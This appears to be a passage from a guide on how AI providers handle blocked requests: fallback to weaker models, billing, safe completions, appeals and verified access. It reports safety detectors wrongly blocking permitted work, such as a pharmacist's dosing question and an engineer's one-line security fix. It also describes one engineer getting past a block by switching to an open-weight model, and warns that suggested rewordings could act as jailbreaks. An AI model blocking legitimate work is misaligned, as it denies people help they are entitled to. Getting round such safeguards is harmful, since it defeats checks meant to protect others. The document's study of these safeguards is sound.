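Suppose the hospital's application sends the pharmacist's question to Fable 5 with fallback switched on. A detector blocks the question and reports the category "bio". Within the same call, the API runs the same request on the model that Anthropic recommends for that category. The response names the model that answered. It also contains a marker with both models' names and the category, and a usage record that lists every attempt. If the block comes before any output, the pharmacist may notice only a longer wait.

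Anthropic doesn't publish the API's routing for each model. The app routing below comes from Anthropic's help page for Fable and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Flagged subject | From Fable 5 or 5.1 | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Frontier model development | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No detector |
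| Extracting the model's reasoning | An Opus model | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

The category matters because a model can be a suitable substitute in one subject and not in another. Opus 5 can take biology questions from Fable 5 because its biology safeguards are similar to those of Opus 4.8. In cybersecurity, Opus 5 has stricter detectors, and the requests they flag fall back to Opus 4.8, so a flagged request sent to Opus 5 might just be blocked again.

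In the API, requests for the model's internal reasoning have no recommended fallback, and Anthropic tells developers to change the prompt instead. Developers can replace the default routing with their own list of up to three permitted models, which the API tries in order. A hospital that has tested a particular model for clinical questions would want to do this. If every model on the list declines, the application receives the last refusal.

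The API keeps the conversation on the fallback model for about an hour, which avoids paying for attempts that the detector would probably block, but it may try the original model again at any time. It stores a fingerprint of the conversation rather than its text.

In the apps, users see a notice when the model switches, and a label on the reply shows which model wrote it. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. If users turn off the setting "Switch models when a message is flagged", a block pauses the conversation instead, and they can edit the message or manually send it to a weaker model.

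### When the fallback is busy

Each model has a rate limit, which caps how many requests a customer can send it in a given time. If the fallback model has reached its limit or is overloaded, the API returns the original refusal without trying it. The pharmacist then gets no answer, even though the developer set up fallback correctly.

Anthropic advises developers to set the fallback model's limit according to the number of refusals they expect. The load will be well above that number if conversations stay on the fallback model after a refusal. If the detector blocks 60 conversations a minute and each continues for four more turns, the fallback model receives about 300 requests a minute, and a stricter detector could suddenly double that.

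A refusal of this kind includes the name of a model to try directly, so "Try again in a minute" is good advice if the application sends the question to that model rather than back to Fable 5. Only a detector's block triggers fallback, so it doesn't protect against an outage of the original model. If Fable 5 is overloaded, the application receives an error.

Developers can also leave some requests without a fallback. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that every request needs its own fallback setting, and that new requests from features such as retry buttons often lack it. When several agents work in one session, only the blocked agent moves to the weaker model.

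### Who pays for a blocked request

When Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic did not charge for requests that a detector blocked before any output. By September it was charging for these requests in three categories: biology, frontier model development and extraction of the model's reasoning. Those blocked for cybersecurity or general harms, or without a category, remained free. If a block interrupts a reply, Anthropic charges for the input and the text already sent, whatever the category.

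Anthropic's sample response gives token counts for a worked example. Fable 5 declines a request that it counts as 535 input tokens. Opus 4.8 counts the same request as 412 tokens and writes an answer of 264. At launch, Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, double the price of Opus 4.8, according to mcp.directory's *Fable 5 in Claude Code*. With those prices, the cost of a fallback answer is:

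refused input × $10 per million (charged categories only) + fallback input × $5 per million + output × $25 per million

The table gives the cost of 1,000 such requests.

| What happens | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's detector blocks the request, with no fallback | $0 | $5.35 |
| Fable 5's detector blocks the request and Opus 4.8 answers | $8.66 | $14.01 |
| Fable 5 answers in 264 tokens | $18.55 | $18.55 |

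Sending the biology questions directly to Opus 4.8 would cost $8.66, so going through Fable 5 first adds 62% to the cost. A toxicology service that expects most of its questions to trigger the detector should skip Fable 5 for those questions.

Switching models can cost much more in a long conversation. A model keeps a processed copy of the earlier text, called a prompt cache, which makes the next turn cheaper. Another model can't use that copy, so it has to process the text again. For a conversation of 200,000 tokens, creating the cache on Opus 4.8 would cost $1.25 at the lower of the two rates Bricken and colleagues give, while reading an existing one would cost $0.10. Anthropic credits the difference, but developers who write their own retry must claim the credit themselves.

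Anthropic charges for blocks to deter mass probing, and only in the three categories where it measures the fewest wrongful blocks. Even so, most people who pay may be harmless. Anthropic warns that Fable 5 and 5.1 divert a large fraction of dual-use biology questions, so a toxicologist may pay for many blocks that Anthropic intended.

The charge is half a cent in the worked example, but it would be $2 for a 200,000-token conversation with nothing in the cache. Anthropic could make each account's first few refusals a day free and charge for the rest. That would spare most pharmacists and still charge someone who sends thousands of probes.

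### OpenAI's rerouting of cybersecurity requests

OpenAI used a form of fallback for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026. A fast detector picked out content about cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then judged how risky it was. According to OpenAI's system card, the company used these judgements to send some high-risk traffic to a less capable model and to track risk across each account. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) identifies the substitute as GPT-5.2 and describes a notice telling users about the switch. After repeated flags, OpenAI could reroute all of an account's requests until the user obtained verified access or the restriction expired.

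OpenAI accepted many wrongful flags to catch more dangerous requests. On a deliberately difficult set of test prompts, the reasoning model caught 77.8% of the risky ones, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were risky. These figures would be different for ordinary traffic. A wrongful flag is less harmful when it leads to rerouting instead of a refusal, because the user still gets an answer. Rerouting a whole account is harder to justify with a detector this imprecise, because a security engineer's ordinary work could trigger enough flags to get the account rerouted, which would weaken answers to unrelated questions.

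In July, OpenAI made its detectors stricter for GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. To reduce the disruption, OpenAI let users of ChatGPT and Codex retry a prompt on a less capable model.

According to OpenAI's help page from that summer, Codex users could wait for an extra safety check to finish or retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and weaker model. OpenAI promised not to switch models silently through this control. This gave users more choice than Claude's automatic switch, but they had to choose before they knew whether the check would block the answer. By late July, the revised page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, no longer mentioned the retry and advised users to narrow the request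 or contact support.

OpenAI still reroutes some requests. According to its November 2026 guidance for customers with verified access, its safety systems may block, slow or reroute a request, and users may see a notice that a fallback model received it. For the company's specialised cybersecurity models, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes an error code, "cyber_policy", and a temporary loss of access, but no automatic fallback, so developers who want one have to build it.

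### Whether a weaker answer is better than none

Many customers see fallback as a downgrade they did not ask for. According to mcp.directory, within two days of Fable 5's launch users were asking on a Reddit forum why their sessions kept silently switching models. Constellation Research thought Anthropic's visible notices would not satisfy everyone, but considered them more transparent.

The complaint about money is only partly right, because Anthropic charges the weaker model's price for a fallback answer. But subscribers can still pay for the blocked request. On the Pro plan, Fable models run on pay-as-you-go credits, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, so a blocked biology question would use credits before Opus answered.

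The complaint about quality is stronger, because one block can affect many answers. If the pharmacist asks about the painkiller and then asks 15 questions about a spreadsheet, the weaker model may answer all 16, even though only the painkiller question triggered the detector. In the apps, the pharmacist can switch back to the original model, but the painkiller question may trigger the detector again unless they edit it first.

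The notice may also fail to reach the person who relies on the answer. The API gives the developer the name of the model that answered, but the pharmacist sees it only if the application displays it. When Fable 5 launched, a streamed reply had no marker if the block came before any output. Anthropic has since added one, but later turns that go straight to the fallback model still lack it. Developers can identify those turns from the response's model name and usage record. A benchmark that records only the requested model will attribute Opus's answers to Fable 5.

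A clearly labelled answer from a weaker model is more useful to the pharmacist than no answer, because they can check the dose in a reference book. But it can be worse than no answer for a company that has approved only one model for clinical work, or for an agent halfway through a large change to a program, where the weaker model could introduce mistakes that take longer to find than restarting the task would take.

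Automatic fallback is therefore a good default for conversation. Unattended work should pause after a block unless the developer has tested the fallback model on the same tasks. People running benchmarks should report the original model's results separately from the fallback model's. In every case, the application should label each answer the fallback model writes, including those on later turns.

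### Safe completions

A provider can change what the model is allowed to write instead of changing the model. OpenAI introduced a training method for this, called safe completions, with GPT-5 in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem it addresses with a question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's earlier o3 model gave exact electrical specifications when the question was phrased like an engineering exercise, but refused when the same request was worded more suspiciously.

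GPT-5 declined to give the figures and told the user what it was leaving out. It then pointed to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered a circuit template without numbers. A licensed pyrotechnician could use that reply, and it would give much less help to someone building a bomb.

The training has two stages. First, the model learns from examples of full answers, general answers without operational detail, and refusals that offer an alternative. Then it practises writing replies, and two other models score each one from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety. The reward is:

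reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose the policy forbids giving the toxic dose. A reply that includes it might score 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. "I can't help with that" might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. An account of the risk factors for liver damage that leaves out the dose might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give the general account. The helpfulness score also counts useful alternatives, so a refusal that offers them can earn a high reward even when the model can't safely answer any part of the question.

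The researchers tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four replies to each. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The model trained on safe completions was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about equally safe on the rest. Its safe replies to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

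Part of that gain comes from the scale. A bare refusal scores 1, safety advice without a direct answer scores 2, and a concrete alternative can score 3, so a model that adds alternatives to its refusals will score higher even if the user gets none of the information they asked for. The gain in safety on unclear prompts is better evidence for the method. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* also reports that unsafe replies from models trained this way were less severe.

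These results are from 2025, on models OpenAI has since replaced. OpenAI kept the approach for GPT-5.3-Codex, which it trained to answer low-risk security questions fully and to leave the dangerous detail out of its answers to high-risk ones. OpenAI also kept its detectors, and with GPT-5.6 it added some that read the model's activations and can stop an answer while the model is writing it.

A detector can prevent a safe completion by blocking the request before it reaches the model. A provider that wants limited answers must therefore let uncertain requests through. It could block requests that score above 0.90 and send those between 0.50 and 0.90 to the model, with an instruction to leave out operational detail and say what was left out. An output detector would then check the reply. The pharmacist's question, which scored 0.62, would get a limited answer. The provider should first test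 this arrangement on new prompts, because Cognetti and Krishnamachari's gain from checking replies to requests with middling scores disappeared when they tested it on new ones.

### Suggesting a question the service can answer

Some services advise users to reword a blocked request. In its default notice for GPT-5.5, OpenAI told people whose chat it had flagged for cybersecurity risk to try rephrasing if the flag seemed wrong. On a later help page, it advised users to focus on defence and leave out unnecessary exploit details, but warned that new wording does not change whether a request is allowed.

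A service can do more of the work of finding another route itself. *Carolina Guide* (Torkian and Zhou, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about academic rules at the University of South Carolina. It refuses to recommend courses or to guess how the university will decide a student's petition. When it rejects a question as outside its scope, it searches the published policies for the question's main terms. If it finds a match, it writes new questions that those policies can answer and shows them as buttons. A student who asks which electives to take might be offered a question about whether one course can count towards two programmes. The search adds about 150 milliseconds.

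In a test of 30 queries, the assistant refused 12 of 14 forbidden requests and answered 14 of 15 harmless ones. With so few forbidden requests, the true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 98%. The test did not measure whether the suggestions help. Torkian and Zhou left that to later user studies, which would measure clicks, satisfaction and irrelevant suggestions.

Counting only clicks on suggestions would overstate the benefit of offering them. If 300 of 1,000 blocked users click on a suggestion and 90 of them then get what they needed, the feature has helped 9% of blocked users, not 30%.

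The method needs changes before a provider uses it with a detector for dangerous requests. A bad suggestion in Carolina Guide wastes a student's time, but if the provider suggested a rewording that got a dangerous request past the detector, it would be supplying a jailbreak. It is safer to choose suggestions from questions that experts have already approved. For the pharmacist, these could include how hospitals treat an overdose of the painkiller and which blood tests show liver damage. The provider should run every suggestion through the detector before showing it, since offering one that gets blocked would be worse than offering none.

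### Referring the user to a person or service

A referral carries the least risk of giving someone dangerous information, and it may be the only way for the pharmacist to get an authoritative answer. The main drawback is delay. Before the University of South Carolina built its assistant, students waited 24 to 48 hours for an adviser's email and two to seven days for an appointment. Torkian and Zhou's system still refers students to advisers when it finds no relevant policy, so those students still have to wait.

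A pharmacist with a patient at the counter can't wait long for an answer. For urgent subjects, the service should offer only contacts who can respond immediately, and choose them by country and opening hours. Somebody has to check the phone numbers regularly. The application should also let the pharmacist copy the blocked question, so they don't have to retype it for the person who takes the call.

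A referral to a verified-access programme may help users with later work, but it won't get them an answer today. A support address won't either, unless someone monitors it around the clock.

A service can also offer a referral alongside another route. The hospital's application could show the drug reference and the poisons line as soon as the detector blocks the question, while the fallback model writes its answer. If the fallback model is busy or refuses too, the pharmacist already has both referrals.

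## Handling reports, appeals and verified access

A pharmacist who thinks a block was a mistake may want the provider to correct the detector, answer the blocked question, or stop blocking similar questions in future. Each request needs a different remedy, but services often provide only one feedback link for all three.

| Remedy | What it changes | What the pharmacist gets today |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The detector, if the provider later retrains it or moves the threshold | Nothing |
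| Appeal | The decision about this request or account | An answer, if somebody reviews the case in time |
| Verified access | Later decisions about an approved user or organisation | Usually nothing, because approval takes days or weeks |

Only an appeal could release the answer about the painkiller, and even a fast one would probably take hours. A pharmacist with a patient waiting needs a fallback model, a drug reference or a poisons line, so the refusal message should list those before any complaints link.

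### What Anthropic offers after a block

Claude users can press a thumbs-down button or choose "Send feedback". Anthropic asks for reports when a block seems unrelated to the subjects its detectors cover, or when legitimate security work keeps triggering fallbacks, and it uses them to narrow the safeguards. A report can eventually help many people, but only if the provider agrees that the block was a mistake. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the August update to Fable 5's biology detector still barred toxicology. A pharmacist who had reported the painkiller block in June would probably have seen no change.

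Formal appeals are for decisions about accounts. People banned by Anthropic can log in and fill in an appeal form, which its Safeguards team reviews. Members of a paused organisation can click "Request a review", and people who have received a warning can dispute it by email. None of these routes covers a single blocked request.

According to Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a block does not by itself indicate a violation. That should reassure the pharmacist, whose account is in good standing, but it also means they have no finding to appeal, and their question is still unanswered.

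A pharmacist who uses the hospital's own application may not have an Anthropic account, so any complaint has to go through the hospital's software team. That team has a reason to take complaints seriously, because Anthropic warns API customers when violations across their whole account reach a certain level. If wrongful blocks count towards that level, a few pharmacists asking ordinary questions could lead Anthropic to warn the hospital.

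### Appeals against account bans

Anthropic publishes how many account appeals lead to reversals. It reported 1,500 reversals for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The number rose to 1,700 in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026) and to 42,000 in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
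|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and the share of successful appeals tripled. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, reviewed appeals more carefully, or received stronger appeals. The totals are not detailed enough to tell which explanations are right. They also include bans for reasons unrelated to dangerous requests, such as opening an account from an unsupported country, so they are poor evidence of how often a detector wrongly blocks a question.

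Some users complain about how Anthropic handles these appeals. No AI Lockout, a student-led campaign, describes a paying Claude subscriber in California who spent three to four weeks appealing a ban. In its final reply, Anthropic refused to reinstate the account because of "a violation of our Usage Policy", without naming the rule or the conduct. This is one family's account, without Anthropic's side, but Anthropic itself warns that replies to appeals are taking longer than normal. A user who isn't told which rule was applied can't correct the problem or show that the reviewer misunderstood.

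Appealing may also involve an identity check. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) describes a policy, due to take effect on 8 July, that lets Anthropic ask for a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a template of the user's facial geometry. Anthropic's spokesperson said the policy applied to a small group of users whose accounts had been flagged but not banned, and was meant to let them appeal. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the identity-checking company Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when it reviews an appeal. Users have criticised Persona's data retention policies and its ties to the investor Peter Thiel, who has also invested in Anthropic.

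Users shouldn't normally have to provide a passport to appeal a single block, because a passport is very little help in judging whether a question about a painkiller, for example, was harmless. It can help settle a dispute about a user's age or identity.

### Verified access on Claude

Anthropic runs separate verified-access programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. The cybersecurity programme is much larger than when it began. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on the company's generally available models block most cyber work, and the programme offers approved defenders three levels of access. The table gives the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

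| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a vulnerability is real | Organisations, and individuals on paid plans | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 people | Two weeks, but currently longer because of demand |
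| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 people | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Individuals need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number, and confirms that it has certain security controls. Higher levels require stronger evidence. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and supply a recent report, contract or client reference.

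Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems, and work for clients needs a separate application. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email from September, limited the change to the uses the customer had described. It kept some activities blocked, including mass data theft and running the servers that control malware. Anthropic also reserved the right to withdraw access.

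An approved user may still get blocked for administrative reasons. On several products, approval has no effect until an administrator assigns it to a workspace or role. If an organisation with Red Team Access exceeds its 75-seat limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces there lose that access until it is back within the limit. A support team should check these settings before treating a verified user's complaint as a detector error.

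Applicants whom Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days with stronger evidence. That won't help all of them, because some refusals depend on the country a company operates in, which it can't easily change. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons for refusal that include an organisation's legal environment and the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over its access.

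The cybersecurity programme doesn't help the pharmacist, because it leaves the biology detectors unchanged. The Life Sciences Verification Program covers biology, but it is for organisations' internal research and development. A hospital's research department might qualify, but a pharmacist checking a prescription probably wouldn't, even though that question is less dangerous than much of the research the programme allows.

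### An engineer's objection to verification

techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is a complaint by a senior product engineer who asked Claude Code to look for security problems in the engineer's own product. Claude found one that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. The engineer looked up the verification programme and objected to waiting several business days, giving up any exemption from data retention, handing over a passport and possibly being rejected anyway. Criminals, the post argues, face none of this, because they can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The engineer eventually used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to confirm the problem and fix it.

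Some of the terms are milder than they appear in the post. Defense Access has a two-day target, though two days is still a long time to wait to change one line. Organisations that already have a data retention exemption for Claude's Fable or Mythos models can keep it for internal work.

The engineer also may not have needed verification for most of this work. Anthropic tells customers that they don't need the programme to review code or patch known issues. If the detector blocked the fix, that was an error, and the right remedy was an appeal or a better detector. Testing whether someone could exploit the flaw is different, since Anthropic places that work under Defense Access. A provider that answers every complaint with a link to its verification programme makes some users apply for access they don't need because its detector was wrong.

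Anthropic justifies identity checks on the grounds that the skills needed to fix a vulnerability can also be used to exploit it. It also keeps data because it considers identity checks alone insufficient. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes attackers who stole business customers' credentials and are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for unusual behaviour. Without that monitoring, an attacker using a verified hospital's leaked password would have looser safeguards and a trusted name.

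To reduce the loss of privacy, Anthropic plans to let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage that they control, with a phased introduction from autumn 2026. It developed this arrangement with more than 100 customers. The arrangement should help companies that worry about trade secrets, but it won't help individuals who object to showing a passport.

The argument about criminals is strongest for tasks that open models can already do, such as the one GLM 5.3 did here. It is weaker for attacks that only the newest models can carry out, because delaying criminals may justify some inconvenience for defenders. For ordinary work, a provider could use a lighter check that lets a developer prove control of a website or code repository within minutes and receive looser detectors for that project only. Attackers could upload somebody else's code to their own repository, so this check should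 permit finding and fixing flaws but not building working exploits.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI launched its equivalent programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity online, and companies could request access for a whole team through their OpenAI representative. OpenAI announced a special-access programme for life-science researchers when it released GPT-5 in 2025.

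ChatGPT users can rate a reply, and people whose accounts OpenAI has deactivated can appeal. OpenAI refers users to support when a single request is flagged. Like Anthropic, it has a clearer process for contesting the loss of an account than for contesting a blocked answer.

Google leaves more of the decision to developers. A developer using Gemini through Google's API can loosen the adjustable filters without proving who they are. This is much faster than applying for verified access, and it suits a hospital whose filter for dangerous content keeps blocking dosing questions. People who use the Gemini app can't change a developer's settings, though they can send feedback on a reply.

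### What research on appeals has found

An appeal can correct a mistake without making people feel fairly treated. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, tested several kinds of appeal in an online experiment about a simulated account suspension. Compared with having no appeal, none of the designs made people rate the decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control.

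The appeals that participants wrote suggest why. Besides disputing the decision, people objected to the purpose of moderation, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. A reviewer who can only confirm or reverse one decision can't answer those complaints. A provider that looks only at appeal outcomes also misses them, so an appeal form should let users choose "the rule is wrong" as well as "the rule doesn't apply to me".

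The experiment measured perceptions, and its participants had not lost a real account. A pharmacist who gets a correct answer after an appeal benefits even if their opinion of the system stays the same. The result is a reason not to add an appeal button merely to improve satisfaction, but it is no reason to leave mistakes uncorrected.

For *Contestability For Content Moderation* (2021), Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues held design workshops with people from communities that had had bad experiences with moderation. Participants wanted better communication, more compassion, and representation of people like them in how platforms make decisions. For a detector, representation could mean asking hospital pharmacists to comment on the written rules before training, which would prevent some appeals.

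In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues asked people to choose between processes for reviewing algorithmic decisions, varying the reviewer, the procedure and the time taken. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result, and rated human review with participation as the fairest. Providers can't easily offer all three, because human review takes longer than automated review and hearing from the user adds another step. A short text box is a reasonable compromise, since the pharmacist can explain the question once without waiting for a conversation.

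### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, a 2022 European law on online intermediaries, already requires some online services to explain and review their decisions. It divides these duties among three articles.

| Article | Which services | What they must do | Does it cover a blocked private question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Hosting services, which store information for their users | Give specific reasons for a restriction, including the rule, the facts, any use of automation and how to challenge it | Open to argument |
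| 20 | Online platforms, which also distribute users' information to the public; small firms are exempt | Accept free complaints for at least six months, and not decide them by automation alone | Probably not |
| 21 | The same platforms | Cooperate with certified outside bodies that settle disputes, whose decisions are not binding | Probably not |

Articles 20 and 21 are unlikely to help the pharmacist, because a private conversation isn't distributed to the public. They may apply to other features of the same product, such as a page where users publish their chats.

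Article 17 is harder to rule out. A chat service that stores conversations arguably hosts them, and the article covers partial suspensions of service imposed because a user's content breaks the provider's terms. On this reading, refusing to process the pharmacist's question would be a small partial suspension, and the provider would have to give a reason.

On the other reading, the detector withholds an answer that would have come from the provider, not the user, and removes nothing the pharmacist has stored. The block also might not be based on a breach of the terms, since Anthropic's own policy separates blocks from violations.

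Anthropic's published position is closer to the second reading. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) treats only some aspects of the Claude.ai chat service as covered by the law, and lists prompt classifiers among the protections that apply to aspects the law does not cover. This is one company's view of its own duties, and the report's overview does not discuss individual blocks.

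The second reading fits a single blocked question better, because Article 17 mainly concerns what a service does to users' accounts or the content they supply. The first reading becomes much stronger if repeated blocks lead to a suspension, because the article explicitly mentions suspensions. A provider would be unwise to design its refusal path around this distinction. Recording the reason for every block takes little effort, and the provider will need that record if a block later contributes to a ban.

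According to the European Commission, outside bodies certified under the law reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, reported in 2025 that it had overturned the platform's decision in more than three quarters of its first 1,500 or so rulings. Some of these were default rulings for the user because the platform had not supplied the content, so the rate partly reflects missing content rather than bad moderation.

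### Why reversal rates mislead

Reversal rates don't measure how often a detector is wrong, though they are tempting to use because providers already have them. In the earlier example, a detector screened a million requests and blocked 5,000 harmless ones and 95 harmful ones. If users appealed 105 of those 5,095 blocks and reviewers reversed 70, the reversal rate would be about 67%, even though about 98% of all the blocked requests were harmless.

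| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals that succeeded (the reversal rate) | 70 ÷ 105 | 67% |
| Blocks that reviewers reversed | 70 ÷ 5,095 | 1.4% |
| Blocks that were wrongful | 5,000 ÷ 5,095 | 98% |
| Harmless requests that the detector blocked | 5,000 ÷ 999,900 | 0.5% |

A provider could accurately advertise that it had to reverse only 1.4% of a detector's blocks, while a critic could reply, just as accurately, that 98% of those blocks were wrong.

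The reversal rate depends heavily on who appeals and how strictly reviewers judge the appeals. If the provider demanded proof of a profession, perhaps only 30 people would appeal, and reviewers might reverse 27 of the blocks. The rate would rise to 90%, even though the detector had not changed and fewer people got an answer. If reviewers instead deferred to the detector and reversed only 20 of the original 105, the rate would fall to 19% and the detector would seem more accurate.

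To estimate what share of blocks are wrong, the provider should also review a random sample of them, whether or not anybody complained. If 196 of 200 sampled blocks were wrong, the true share is probably between about 95% and 99%. Reviewing the sample takes ten hours at three minutes per block.

The sample also includes people who never appeal. Some give up, some can't use a form in English, and some never learn of the block because it happened inside an agent's task. Suppose 20% of the wrongful blocks in the sample involved requests in Turkish, but only 2% of the appeals came from Turkish speakers. The provider would then know that its appeal process was failing Turkish speakers, which it couldn't have learned from appeals alone.

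Rare subjects need a larger sample. If toxicology accounts for 2% of blocks, a random sample of 200 blocks will contain about four toxicology questions. The provider can review an extra 100 from that subject, then weight each subject by its share of all blocks when it calculates the overall rate.

Reviewers can check a sample only if someone has kept the text. If a customer is exempt from data retention, its own staff could review a sample and send the provider only the counts.

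### A procedure for appealing a block

The refusal message should include a case number and a button to request a review. When the application receives the block, it creates the number and links it to the provider's identifier for the blocked request. The pharmacist then doesn't have to describe what happened, and the hospital's software team can forward the case to whichever company runs the detector.

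The case must include everything the detector read. For the painkiller question, that may include the application's instructions, an attached file and earlier messages. A reviewer who saw only "hello!" in Famulare's case would have reversed the block without finding the cause. Before sending the case, the pharmacist should be able to read its contents and hide a patient's name. The form should mark any hidden text, because those words may have triggered the detector. It should also ask the pharmacist to explain in one or two sentences what they were trying to do.

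The reviewer should be a person who knows the subject and did not set the threshold. They should decide before seeing the detector's score, so it doesn't influence them. A language model can group duplicate cases and sort the queue, but it should not reject appeals by itself, since it may make the same mistakes as the detector.

Reviewing the 105 appeals in the example would take about 26 hours at 15 minutes each. At the same rate of appeals, a service with a billion requests would need about 26,000 hours, or roughly 13 people working for a year. That is a lot of work, but the provider would avoid much of it by wrongly blocking fewer requests or deciding identical cases together.

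A reviewer needs more than a choice between upholding and reversing, because some harmless requests fall within the safety margin.

| Finding | What the pharmacist receives | What happens to the detector |
|---|---|---|
| The policy allows the request | The answer, and an apology for the mistake | The case goes into retraining |
| The request is harmless, but the provider blocks this kind on purpose | That explanation, and another route such as verified access | The case counts as a harmless request blocked, and informs the next review of the margin |
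| The policy forbids the request | The policy area, and any help the policy allows | The case goes into the tests for missed harm |

When reviewers reverse a block, such as one on a pharmacist's question, they should run the question through the model, read the reply and send it to the user, because asking the user to try again could lead to another block. The exception should apply only to that text, and the provider should remove any mark the block left on the account.

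Someone planning a poisoning can also appeal and falsely claim to be a pharmacist. Reviewers should therefore judge what the answer would enable, and send the user to verified access if the decision depends on their profession. Limiting each account to a few open appeals would keep attackers from using reviewers to test different wordings.

Two working days is a reasonable deadline for deciding most appeals, and the message should state it so that users with urgent questions don't wait for a decision. If the provider misses the deadline on a low-risk request, such as one for a crude joke, the appeal can succeed automatically. If the subject is dangerous, the block should stay in place while a more senior reviewer takes over the case, and the provider should give the user a new decision date.

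A second reviewer should confirm a reversal before it enters the training data, because reviewers make mistakes and an attacker who won several appeals could train the detector to allow something harmful. The team can then write several new wordings of the question and divide them between the training data and the hidden test sets. Once an updated detector passes its tests, the application can use the case number to tell the pharmacist that the question now works.
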